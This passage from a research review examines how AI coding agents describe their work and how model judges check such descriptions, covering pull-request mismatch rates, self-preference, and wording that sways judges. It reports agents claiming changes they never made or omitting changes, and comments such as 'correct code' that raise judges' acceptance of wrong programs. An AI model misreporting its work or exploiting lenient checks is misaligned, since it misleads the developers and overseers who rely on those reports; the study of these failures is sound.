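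Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, describe their work in pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before merging). *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The researchers flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and under 1% for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

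The flags came from a simple formula that bases 30% of the score on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, 40% on whether the types of file it mentions changed, and 30% on whether its wording fits the type of task. The researchers chose the cut-off using 600 pull requests they labelled by hand. On those 600, the formula flagged 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were right. It doesn't check what the code does, so a description that falsely claims a bug is fixed can pass if the right kinds of file changed.

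Two annotators then sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or placeholder text. Some of the changes claimed but not made may be unfinished work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest.

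*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their diffs. But similarity is weak evidence of truth, because a false description can mention all the right files and functions. The researchers in the study of 23,247 pull requests also tried an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning. It flagged 60% of all the descriptions, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right.

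People who check each claim find far more errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of agents' reports to developers against logs of the agents' work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The 37% is a broader measure than the 1.7% because it covers claims about tests and deployment as well as code, includes claims that merely go beyond the evidence, and counts any report with at least one bad claim.

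### Whether checking claim by claim helps

Yang and colleagues used these reports to compare two judges, both built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and able to read the agent's logs. One was asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The other, FaithDetector, listed the checkable claims, compared each with the logs, and looked for the types of error that the researchers had found in earlier cases.

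The published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims tested were false or unsupported. The counts below follow from those rates.

| | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims missed | 195 of 484 | 63 of 484 |
| False acceptance rate | 40.3% | 13.0% |
| Good claims flagged | 78 of 1,872 | 42 of 1,872 |
| False rejection rate | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Bad claims among those accepted | 9.8% | 3.3% |

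FaithDetector improved both error rates, unlike most of the prompt changes for commit messages. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, but the plain question did not.

Some of the improvement may come from telling the judge what counts as unfaithful. The researchers designed FaithDetector around their own definition of an unfaithful claim and used the same definition to label the test reports, while the plain question left the judge to work out what "unfaithful" meant. Without a version that has the definition but doesn't list the claims, there is no way to tell how much listing the claims helped.

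A smaller study also supports listing the claims before checking them. In *Uncovering Code Insights*, Nevo, Raz and Yorav (2025) tested four ways of prompting a judge on 30 explanations. The best used one prompt to check the quality of the writing and another to list and check the claims. It caught 8 of the 9 explanations with unsupported claims (89%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 17 acceptable ones (18%). Some of the errors were planted, and with only nine explanations containing unsupported claims, one different verdict would change the detection rate by 11 percentage points.

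In *HalluJudge*, by contrast, judges scored slightly lower when a multi-step prompt told them to trace each claim in a code-review comment to specific lines of the diff. Gemini 3 reached an F1 of 0.79 with this prompt and 0.82 with a direct question, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.74 and 0.75. The test had 143 comments, only 32 of them unsupported, so these differences could be due to chance. Current models may also do some of this tracing unprompted, and a diff is much shorter than the logs of a long coding session.

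The size of that test also casts doubt on the 15% false acceptance rate given earlier for the study's best prompt. That rate corresponds to a recall of 0.85, but with 32 comments the nearest possible values are 0.84 (27 comments) and 0.88 (28 comments). The published recall is probably an average over supported and unsupported comments, so the false acceptance rate could be quite different.

In another small check, a judge was slightly too strict. *Solver to System* (2026) examines models' reasons for calling faulty scientific code invalid. An expert and a model judge each reviewed 20 explanations that correctly called the code invalid. They agreed on whether the explanation made a false claim about the code in 18 cases, and in the other two, only the judge reported a false claim. The expert found false claims in four of the 10 explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

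### What the base rates mean for a judge

The share of texts with an error depends on the model, the task and the definition of an error. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) trained three small models to write commit messages and review comments, and report error figures for them in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*.

| Text | Writers | Share with an error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
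| Java summaries | seven open-weight models | 32% | Maharaj and colleagues |
| Commit messages | three small trained models | 14–22% | Liu and colleagues |
| Review comments | the same three models | 43–47% | Liu and colleagues |
| Review comments | Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5 | 22% | *HalluJudge* |
| Agents' work reports | coding agents | 37% | Yang and colleagues |

Some of these errors are not misdescriptions. For example, Liu and colleagues also count review comments that only summarise the change. Labels for natural errors are also less certain than labels for planted ones. In two trial rounds, Liu and colleagues' annotators had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.30 to 0.56 before they discussed their disagreements.

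The share of claims that are bad affects how far developers can trust a judge's flags, as well as its acceptances. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra the plain question, about a fifth of the claims were bad and 79% of its flags were right. If only 2% of the claims had been bad, 23% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates, and most of developers' checking time would have gone to false alarms.

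Judging claim by claim also makes long texts more likely to be rejected. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.2% of good claims, as FaithDetector did, and rejects any text with a flagged claim. If its mistakes are independent, it would reject 13% of entirely correct texts with 6 claims and 42% of those with 24. Incorrect texts are most likely to be accepted when they contain only one error. Under the same assumption, a judge that misses 40% of bad claims would miss all three in a text with three bad claims only about 6% of the time.

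### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Claim-by-claim checking can't find omissions, because it only checks what the text says. The vague explanations in Khatib and colleagues' study would pass, since every statement in them is true. So would many of the pull-request descriptions that left out significant changes. To find an omission, a judge has to list what matters in the code and look for it in the text. Bae and colleagues and Maharaj and colleagues deliberately leave completeness out of their measures. If such a measure were used as a training reward, a model could raise its score by saying less.

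Entity tracing also cannot check sentences that name nothing in the code, such as "This is safe to run twice". It can miss an entity when its name in the summary differs from the one in the code, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`.

Judges accepted commit messages altered to state a wrong purpose more often than messages altered in any other way. Splitting the text into claims doesn't supply the missing evidence of purpose, but project records sometimes can. Nevo and colleagues' tool collects the commit messages, pull requests and issue reports behind a piece of code, and its judge checks each claim against both these records and the code. This works only if someone recorded the correct reason for the code.

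Claims about what caused a bug are also hard to judge. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study blamed silent audio on a component that, it said, "doesn't carry audio data". The agent's tests had not isolated that component, and the fix that later worked also bypassed several other parts. A judge can reject the claim as unsupported but can't tell from those records whether it is false.

Some claims are wrong only under certain conditions. Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected, and 21% of them described behaviour that the code did not have in some situation. One agent said that a function filtered out certain sessions, and its tests passed, but under one condition the function returned early and skipped the filter. As with `last_items` and its zero case, a judge can single out the false sentence and still accept it if the judge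 doesn't consider the input that makes it false.

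## Code summaries rated by models and by people, and whether models favour their own

Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. Close agreement suggests that the judge could replace the raters, but it shows how many wrong summaries the judge accepts only if the raters also marked which summaries were wrong. Crupi and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 5, so their study measures how well judges agree with people about a summary and only indirectly how well they detect errors.

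The researchers chose 198 long functions from a published benchmark, half in Java and half in Python. Each function came with a summary by its original developer, and five models each wrote another: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three sizes of CodeLlama, an open-weight model for code. A few outputs were empty, which left 1,163 summaries. Three of nine people with computing degrees rated each summary on content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability. The same five models then judged every summary, including their own, and the researchers compared each score with the median of the three human ratings. They also tried three DeepSeek Coder models as judges, but dropped them because these models gave no usable scores for more than half of the summaries.

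### How closely the judges agreed with people

Only GPT-4-turbo came close to the human ratings of content adequacy. Its Krippendorff's alpha with the median rating was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.81 and 0.69. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 and 0.17. The three CodeLlama models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 on Java, which is no better than chance, and did no better on Python. GPT-4-turbo agreed less with people on conciseness (0.40 and 0.36) and fluency (0.29 and 0.44).

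Giving GPT-4-turbo the human raters' scoring guidelines lowered its alpha for content adequacy to 0.52 for Java and 0.55 for Python. Asking it to reason step by step raised the Java figure slightly, to 0.60, but lowered the Python figure to 0.51.

Crupi and colleagues use a bias coefficient to show whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, which alpha doesn't show. The coefficient is the judge's score minus the median human score, averaged over the summaries. For example, people gave CodeLlama 7B's Java summaries an average of 2.88 for content adequacy and GPT-4-turbo gave them 3.51, so the coefficient is 3.51 − 2.88 = +0.63. The table shows the average scores for Java, with the published coefficients in brackets. Some differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.

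| Writer of the summaries | People | GPT-4-turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 4.68 | 4.81 (+0.13) | 4.98 (+0.30) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.11 | 4.51 (+0.39) | 4.84 (+0.73) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 3.80 | 4.00 (+0.20) | 4.80 (+1.00) |
| CodeLlama 13B | 3.68 | 3.81 (+0.13) | 4.72 (+1.04) |
| Original developers | 2.97 | 3.26 (+0.29) | 3.75 (+0.78) |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2.88 | 3.51 (+0.63) | 4.46 (+1.59) |

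Both judges overrated the weakest summaries most. GPT-3.5-turbo gave CodeLlama 7B's summaries an average of 4.46, which means at least 73% of them got a 4 or a 5. Anyone who accepted every summary with a score of 4 or more would have accepted most of these, even though people rated them lowest.

The maximum score of 5 explains part of this pattern, because a summary that people score at 4.68 can be overrated by at most 0.32 points. But low scores don't explain all of it. People rated the developers' summaries about as low as CodeLlama 7B's, yet both judges overrated the developers' summaries only half as much as CodeLlama 7B's and ranked them last. This wasn't a general bias against human writing, since GPT-4-turbo overrated the developers' summaries by 0.76 points on fluency, more than it overrated any others.

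GPT-4-turbo otherwise ranked the six writers in the same order as the raters did. A judge like this can be accurate enough to compare summary-writing tools but too lenient to screen individual summaries. All five judges are now several generations old, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about current models.

### Why content adequacy can hide a false statement

The prompt defined content adequacy as the extent to which a comment summarises all the information that can be inferred from the code, which is a measure of coverage. The wrong explanation of `last_items` covers the order of the items, requests larger than the list and requests for 0 items, so it could score a 5 even though it is wrong about the last of these. "Returns items from the end of a list" is true but could score a 2 because it leaves so much out. The definition doesn't require deducting points for false statements,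 though a strict reader might do so because a false statement can't be inferred from the code.

The human ratings can have the same gap, since the raters scored the same criterion. Crupi and colleagues give no count of summaries with false statements, so nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from their scores. They also chose not to analyse the judges' mistakes on summaries systematically, because scoring three criteria on five-point scales makes it hard to tell a false acceptance from a false rejection.

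Their experiment on code did ask for yes-or-no judgments: eight models decided whether functions met a written requirement, and tests determined the correct answers. GPT-4-turbo, again the best judge, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the right ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the right ones. It was judging code rather than explanations, but these results show how poorly the same model could do when asked about correctness.

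Asking directly about accuracy is one way to close the gap. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, asked a judge how far it agreed that a summary was accurate "independent of other factors". They compared the answers with several existing sets of human ratings. In one set, 30 professional developers had rated the accuracy of Java summaries. Ratings from Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, had a correlation of 0.69 with the developers' ratings when the model was given only the code and the summary. METEOR, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, had a correlation of 0.47.

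Claude's correlation fell to 0.62 when it also saw the reference summary. References are often developers' comments from public repositories, and some are poor. The researchers found that every other type of measure did much worse when the reference was bad, but the judges, which could check the code, did not.

However, scores on separate scales may not measure separate qualities. When Robinson and Kummerfeld asked Claude only whether a summary was concise, its answers correlated more strongly with people's ratings of adequacy (0.59) than with their ratings of conciseness (0.35). In one case it marked a summary down for conciseness because the content was wrong. This overlap helps a little with false acceptance, because an error that the judge notices can lower several scores. The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt asked whether the summary was inaccurate instead of accurate,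 the correlation with human ratings of adequacy dropped from 0.59 to 0.16.

### Why studies disagree about how good the judges are

On an overall quality score, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.47 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for the open-weight OLMo-2 13B. Disagreement among the human raters limits how high these correlations can be. The ratings come from the older collection in which Crupi and colleagues found an alpha of about 0.2 between raters.

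*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for model judges. Twelve code models wrote 150 summaries, and two people scored each one from 1 to 5. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.74, so noisy ratings can't explain the judges' poor results. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.25 and DeepSeek-V2.5's was 0.18, while several smaller judges had negative correlations. ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure, did better than every judge at 0.48. In the same study, GPT-4o reached 0.71 on translations of code from one programming language to another.

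The raters and the judges seem to have judged summaries by different standards. The raters wanted a short statement of the function's purpose, and they saw a reference summary of that kind, which the judges did not see. Many of the models wrote step-by-step accounts, which the raters marked down and the judges did not. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference, so it also penalises a long account when the reference is short. That would explain why it did well here but badly in the study by Robinson and Kummerfeld, where its correlation with overall quality was 0.21.

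In one of the failures, a model described every step of a Java method that goes through the files in a directory, down to the names of the classes. GPT-4o gave the description 5 out of 5, but the raters' average was 2.75. Wang and colleagues fault the description for excess detail and identify no false statement in it, so this isn't a false acceptance. They suggest what they consider a better summary, in which the method "filters out non-directory files". That would usually mean that it drops those files and keeps the directories, but according to the long description, it skips directories and passes the other files on for processing. If the long description is right, the suggested summary is shorter and easier to read but misdescribes the code.

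Wang and colleagues also had judges choose the better of two summaries or call a tie. GPT-4o matched the human preference in 25% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 16% of the time. Studies of self-preference often use such comparisons, so they need to show each pair in both orders.

### Whether judges favoured their own summaries

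Self-preference could raise false acceptance wherever the same model writes and checks an explanation. Little of the research on self-preference concerns explanations of code. Crupi and colleagues tested for it on code summaries, as did Robinson and Kummerfeld, both with judges from 2024 or earlier. Arunkumar's refused-request study also includes a check on models' own explanations. Most other studies use general questions, programs or creative tasks.

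Crupi and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4-turbo's ratings of code summaries. For content adequacy, it rated its own Java summaries 0.13 points higher than people did, and those of the other four models 0.13 to 0.63 points higher. But people gave its summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so its own average rating could have been at most 0.32 points higher. The test could rule out a large bias but would have had trouble detecting a moderate one.

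The researchers don't count CodeLlama 7B's overrating of its own summaries as self-preference, although the statistical test found a large effect. The model overrated its own summaries by 1.14 points and underrated GPT-4-turbo's by 0.68, but it gave the two sets nearly the same average score, 4.02 and 4.00. A judge that gives every summary a 4 will overrate the worst ones, and CodeLlama 7B wrote the worst summaries in the study.

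On Java code, where the judge scores each function 1 or 0 and tests determine the true answer, GPT-4-turbo showed some self-preference. It overestimated the share of correct functions by 41 percentage points for its own code and by an average of 26 points for code from the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible by the usual convention. The other reliable judges showed no such pattern.

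Every judge seemed to prefer models' code to people's by a wide margin, and the researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. But the human solutions had all passed their tests, so a judge could only underestimate them. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 for human-written code means that it rejected 47% of the correct human functions. It rejected 28% of all correct functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct functions written by models. That difference could reflect a preference for models' code or the difficulty of the problems, because the people solved every problem and the models presumably solved the easier ones.

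Robinson and Kummerfeld got contrasting results for two judges. GPT-4o ranked the summaries from GPT-4-based tools as the worst in its set, so it didn't favour its own family. Claude gave summaries written by Claude the highest rating 92.7% of the time. That figure can't establish self-preference, because no people rated the same summaries and no other model's summaries went through the same test. The prompt also told the writing model to include only information that the code supported, so most of the summaries may have deserved the top rating. GPT-4o judged summaries from GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus appears to have judged summaries from Claude 3.5, so neither judge was rating exactly its own model's work. The researchers still recommend, as a precaution, combining a judge's scores with a measure that compares the meaning of the summary and a reference. The judges' scores had almost no relation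 to a summary's length.

### Separating bias from quality

A model that writes better answers than other models should rate its own answers higher. A gap between the scores it gives its own answers and the scores it gives theirs is therefore not evidence of bias.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. The chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The judge picks its own answer 73% of the time both when that answer is better and the judge is unbiased (δ = 1, b = 0) and when the answers are equally good but the judge is biased (δ = 0, b = 1), so its choices alone can't distinguish the two cases.

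They solve this by subtracting σ(δ), the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick the same answer, and call the difference the DBG score. The score is 0.73 − 0.73 = 0 in the unbiased case and 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 in the biased one. The bias coefficient in the summary study works the same way, with human ratings in place of the unbiased judge.

In one of the researchers' comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but they won 54.5% of the time in the reference verdicts, which the researchers call gold judgments. The difference gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 percentage points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

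Small models had much larger biases. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Style accounted for part of the bias. When another model rewrote all the answers in one style, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2.

The method depends on accurate gold judgments, which in *Beyond the Surface* came from three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 answers that people also compared, the panel gave one model a win rate of 66% and the people gave it 63%, but they agreed on individual comparisons only 74% of the time. The panel's mistakes largely cancelled out in the total. The study used general questions, translation and common misconceptions, with no code. With code explanations, the mistakes might not cancel, because judges tend to miss the same errors, as the commit-message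 results suggest. If the panel and the judge both accept a false statement about a boundary case, the DBG score shows no bias. Running the code would provide a better standard, at least for claims about behaviour.

### When the judge wrote the wrong program

Researchers can test programs to check whether a judge is right to prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, which also covers mathematics and factual questions. Eleven open-weight judges compared their own Python programs with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders. The accuracy measures use only pairs in which exactly one program passed its tests.

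Models that wrote better programs were also better judges of programs (correlation 0.90). Much of the models' preference for their own programs was justified. When only one of two programs was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was the correct one 85% of the time. But when its own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 63% of the time.

Both results can hold because a strong model is usually right. Suppose a judge's own program is the correct one in 80 pairs out of 100. If the judge picks its own program in 70 of those 80 pairs and in 12 of the other 20, it is correct in 85% of the cases where it picks its own (70 of 82), but it has also picked its own program in 60% of the pairs where that program was wrong.

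In the main experiments, the judges had to give a verdict without any reasoning. The next table shows how often they preferred their own wrong program to a correct one under three conditions. The last column is for a reasoning model of the same family and size, which writes out a long chain of thought before its verdict.

| Judge | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
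| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 42% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 30% | 5% |

Reasoning helped every judge. The first two columns are directly comparable because the same model judged the same programs. The reasoning models wrote their own programs, and the errors in those may have been easier or harder to spot. A judge could also call a tie, which counts as not preferring its own program, so a lower rate doesn't always mean it found the right answer. Some averages include results that may be based on very few pairs. For example, against the weakest rival, Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own wrong program 16.7% of the time, which could be one pair in six.

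These rates don't show that the judges favoured programs because they had written them. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a program that reflects the misunderstanding, and it may accept that program no matter who wrote it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give the program to an equally capable judge that hadn't made the same mistake, or give the original judge the same wrong program from another author.

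The cause may hardly matter for false acceptance. A model that treats `items[-0:]` as an empty list could write the wrong explanation of `last_items` and then accept it on review. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this, but reasoning through the zero case might. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested programs, not explanations, so how often this happens with explanations is unknown.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

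In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to measure the bias without gold judgments by looking only at pairs of answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10 on five scales, including accuracy and clarity. Two answers count as equal if their overall scores are within 0.25 points. The researchers then measure how often a judge picks its own answer from such a pair, and subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that exclude its own answers. The baseline is meant to remove the effects of position and of a general preference for certain styles.

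A judge that picks at random would appear unbiased on this measure. To exclude such judges, the researchers required each one to choose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a clear difference in quality. Among the judges that passed, the more capable ones were not reliably less biased, and some strong models recognised quality very well but still favoured their own answers. Having the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time, instead of giving a single overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

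The pairs may not be as equal as the method assumes. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is twice the permitted gap. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel over many pairs, but if both scoring models favoured one model's style, that error would remain.

This study used general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and its method would need changes to work for code explanations. If the overall score is a plain average of the five scales, taking one point off for accuracy lowers it by only 0.2. A correct explanation of `last_items` and one with the false statement about 0 items could then count as equally good. A judge that preferred its own correct explanation would appear biased, even though it had caught the error. Researchers would have to match the explanations on whether they are true before matching them on anything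 else.

### What an authorship label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of story ideas instead of written text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own prose. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 ideas from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still characteristic enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

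Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Including those two judges raised the estimate to 0.18 points, so a couple of judges that score almost everything the same can make the average look biased.

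All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Compared with the scores without labels, the "own" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them.

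The labels named no model, so this effect is separate from that of a model's reputation. Reputation may also affect scores. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the name Claude raised blog posts' scores and the name Gemini lowered them, across three commercial judges.

All 13,800 ratings by Chae and colleagues were of story ideas, which have no correct answer. The effect could be smaller for code explanations, because the judge can check them against the code. It could also matter most for the claims that are hardest to check, such as the purpose of a change. Pull requests from coding agents often carry a label showing which agent wrote them, and when a model reviews its own explanation in the same conversation, the conversation shows that it is the author. Developers can easily remove author names and start a new conversation for the review, although this wouldn't correct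 a misunderstanding that the writer and the judge share.

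## Whether fluent or confident wording raises acceptance

Wording, like an authorship label, can sway a judge without making an explanation more accurate. The most direct evidence comes from a study of questions about images, not code. Cai, Wang and colleagues (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, October 2026) showed 14 judges the same answers with and without supporting explanations. Plausible explanations led the judges to accept more wrong answers, and deliberately persuasive ones had no greater effect.

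### The same wrong answer, with and without an explanation

The judges were models that take images as well as text. The 180 questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that models often get wrong. GPT-5.4 mini answered every question and got 96 wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two favourable verdicts as acceptance.

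They then attached different texts to the same answers. For the plain explanation, GPT-5.4 mini received the answer and explained why it was right. The step-by-step explanation was the reasoning the model had produced along with the answer. For the persuasive text, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as threats, storytelling or expert endorsement, and had to keep the original evidence. The two controls were generic filler about examining the image carefully, which named nothing in the image, and reasoning taken from a different question in the same field.

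| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Generic filler | 54.5% | 25.1% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Persuasion | 70.1% | 12.6% |
| Borrowed reasoning | 25.5% | 54.0% |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain explanations, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with persuasion. It rose by about 3 points with filler, so the presence of an explanation alone can't account for the fall. Borrowed reasoning made the judges reject far more answers, both right and wrong, presumably because it supported a different answer.

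Judges sometimes reversed even firm rejections. When a judge had marked an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because judges are not perfectly consistent and the order of the four options varied. The filler results give a rough estimate of how many. With filler, judges accepted 10% of these answers and called 7% "definitely correct".

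The effect depended heavily on the judge. For the eight open-weight judges, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points with each kind of plausible explanation. InternVL3.5-8B went from accepting 58% of wrong answers to 90% with plain explanations, while GPT-5.4 went from 65% to 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna accepted somewhat more on a second set of questions, about the objects in everyday scenes.

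The researchers ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, which may have made them easier to mislead. However, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when the researchers prompted judges to reason before giving a verdict.

Judges were harder to mislead on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easier questions with deliberately wrong answers, the judges' own answers were right 93% of the time. They accepted 16% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and about 23% when given a persuasive one.

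### A more lenient threshold

An explanation could raise false acceptance by making the judge more lenient, so that it accepts more answers of every kind, or by making it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the judge gives each answer an internal score for how right it looks and accepts everything above a threshold. More leniency would then mean a lower threshold, and a weaker ability to discriminate would mean more overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

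Cai and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard method from psychology. It uses the function z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, and smaller shares become negative numbers. Let W be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. Then

- discrimination is d′ = z(W) − z(R), where 0 is guessing and higher is better;
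- the threshold is c = ½[z(W) + z(R)], where lower is more lenient.

With plain explanations, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer (c) dropped a long way, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed. Without explanations, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average (z = −0.192 and −0.729), which gives a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With plain explanations, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6% (z = −0.533 and −1.146), which gives a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84. When the researchers calculated c and d′ for each judge and averaged the results, c fell by 0.39 and d′ rose by 0.04.

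The change in the threshold is well established, since it went the same way for 12 of the 14 judges. The estimate for discrimination is less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ with plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Because the judges' average d′ was only about 0.6 to begin with, a moderate loss or gain is still possible.

A lower threshold reduces accuracy only slightly when about half the answers are wrong, because the judge also accepts more right answers. Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only from 46% to 48% with plain explanations. But the judges accepted 78% of all the answers, up from 67%, although only 47% were right. The acceptance rate would therefore have overestimated how good GPT-5.4 mini was by more with explanations than without.

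Adding an instruction to the prompt can make a lenient judge stricter. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions on 10 judges, using persuasive explanations. The most effective was an instruction to be conservative about accepting answers, which raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% in relative terms. An instruction to work out its own answer first raised the judge's rejection rate by 13%. Warnings that the explanation might bias the judge, or might be persuasive, helped less than either. Results varied by judge, with the conservative instruction raising Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowering InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

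### What made an explanation convincing

Adding rhetoric to a plausible explanation made little difference to how often judges rejected wrong answers. Three models rated the amount of persuasive rhetoric in each text from 1 to 5. Plain explanations averaged 1.52 and the 41 techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0, but a technique's rating did not correlate with its effect on the judges. A plain explanation lowered rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points. Threats, the technique rated most rhetorical, lowered it by 15.2, and packing the text with information, rated least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. Expert endorsement lowered it by 13.9 and an appeal to authority by 11.8. Every persuasive text was a rewrite of reasoning that already supported the answer, so this experiment can't show what effect rhetoric would have without that reasoning.

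The filler is the closest thing in the study to fluency without content, and it didn't raise acceptance. It was the most fluent text by one automatic measure, how predictable each word is to a small language model. But people rated its readability 3.2 out of 5, compared with about 4.8 for the real explanations. It also ended by claiming only "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges slightly more cautious. The texts that did raise acceptance all gave specific support for the answer in question.

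Two differences make it hard to apply these numbers to code. Checking a code explanation may be easier than checking a claim about an image, because the judge compares text with text instead of with a picture it may misread. But Cai and colleagues could separate the answer from its explanation, whereas a code explanation is itself what the judge rates. When they merged the two into one response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main format. If code explanations behave like merged responses, the effect on them could be larger.

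### Comments that vouch for the code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) tested how the wording of comments in code affects language-model judges. The judges decided whether a program met a written requirement. For each of five programming languages, the researchers took 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, with one correct and one wrong program for each problem. They removed all comments from the programs and added new ones, which didn't change how the programs behaved.

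One comment read "correct code". Another attributed the program to an expert, usually with a promise that it would work. A third attributed it to a beginner, with a note that it might contain mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong programs each judge accepted, averaged over the five languages using the published results.

| Judge | No comment | "Correct code" | Expert author | Beginner author |
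|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 51.5% | 42.6% | 34.1% |
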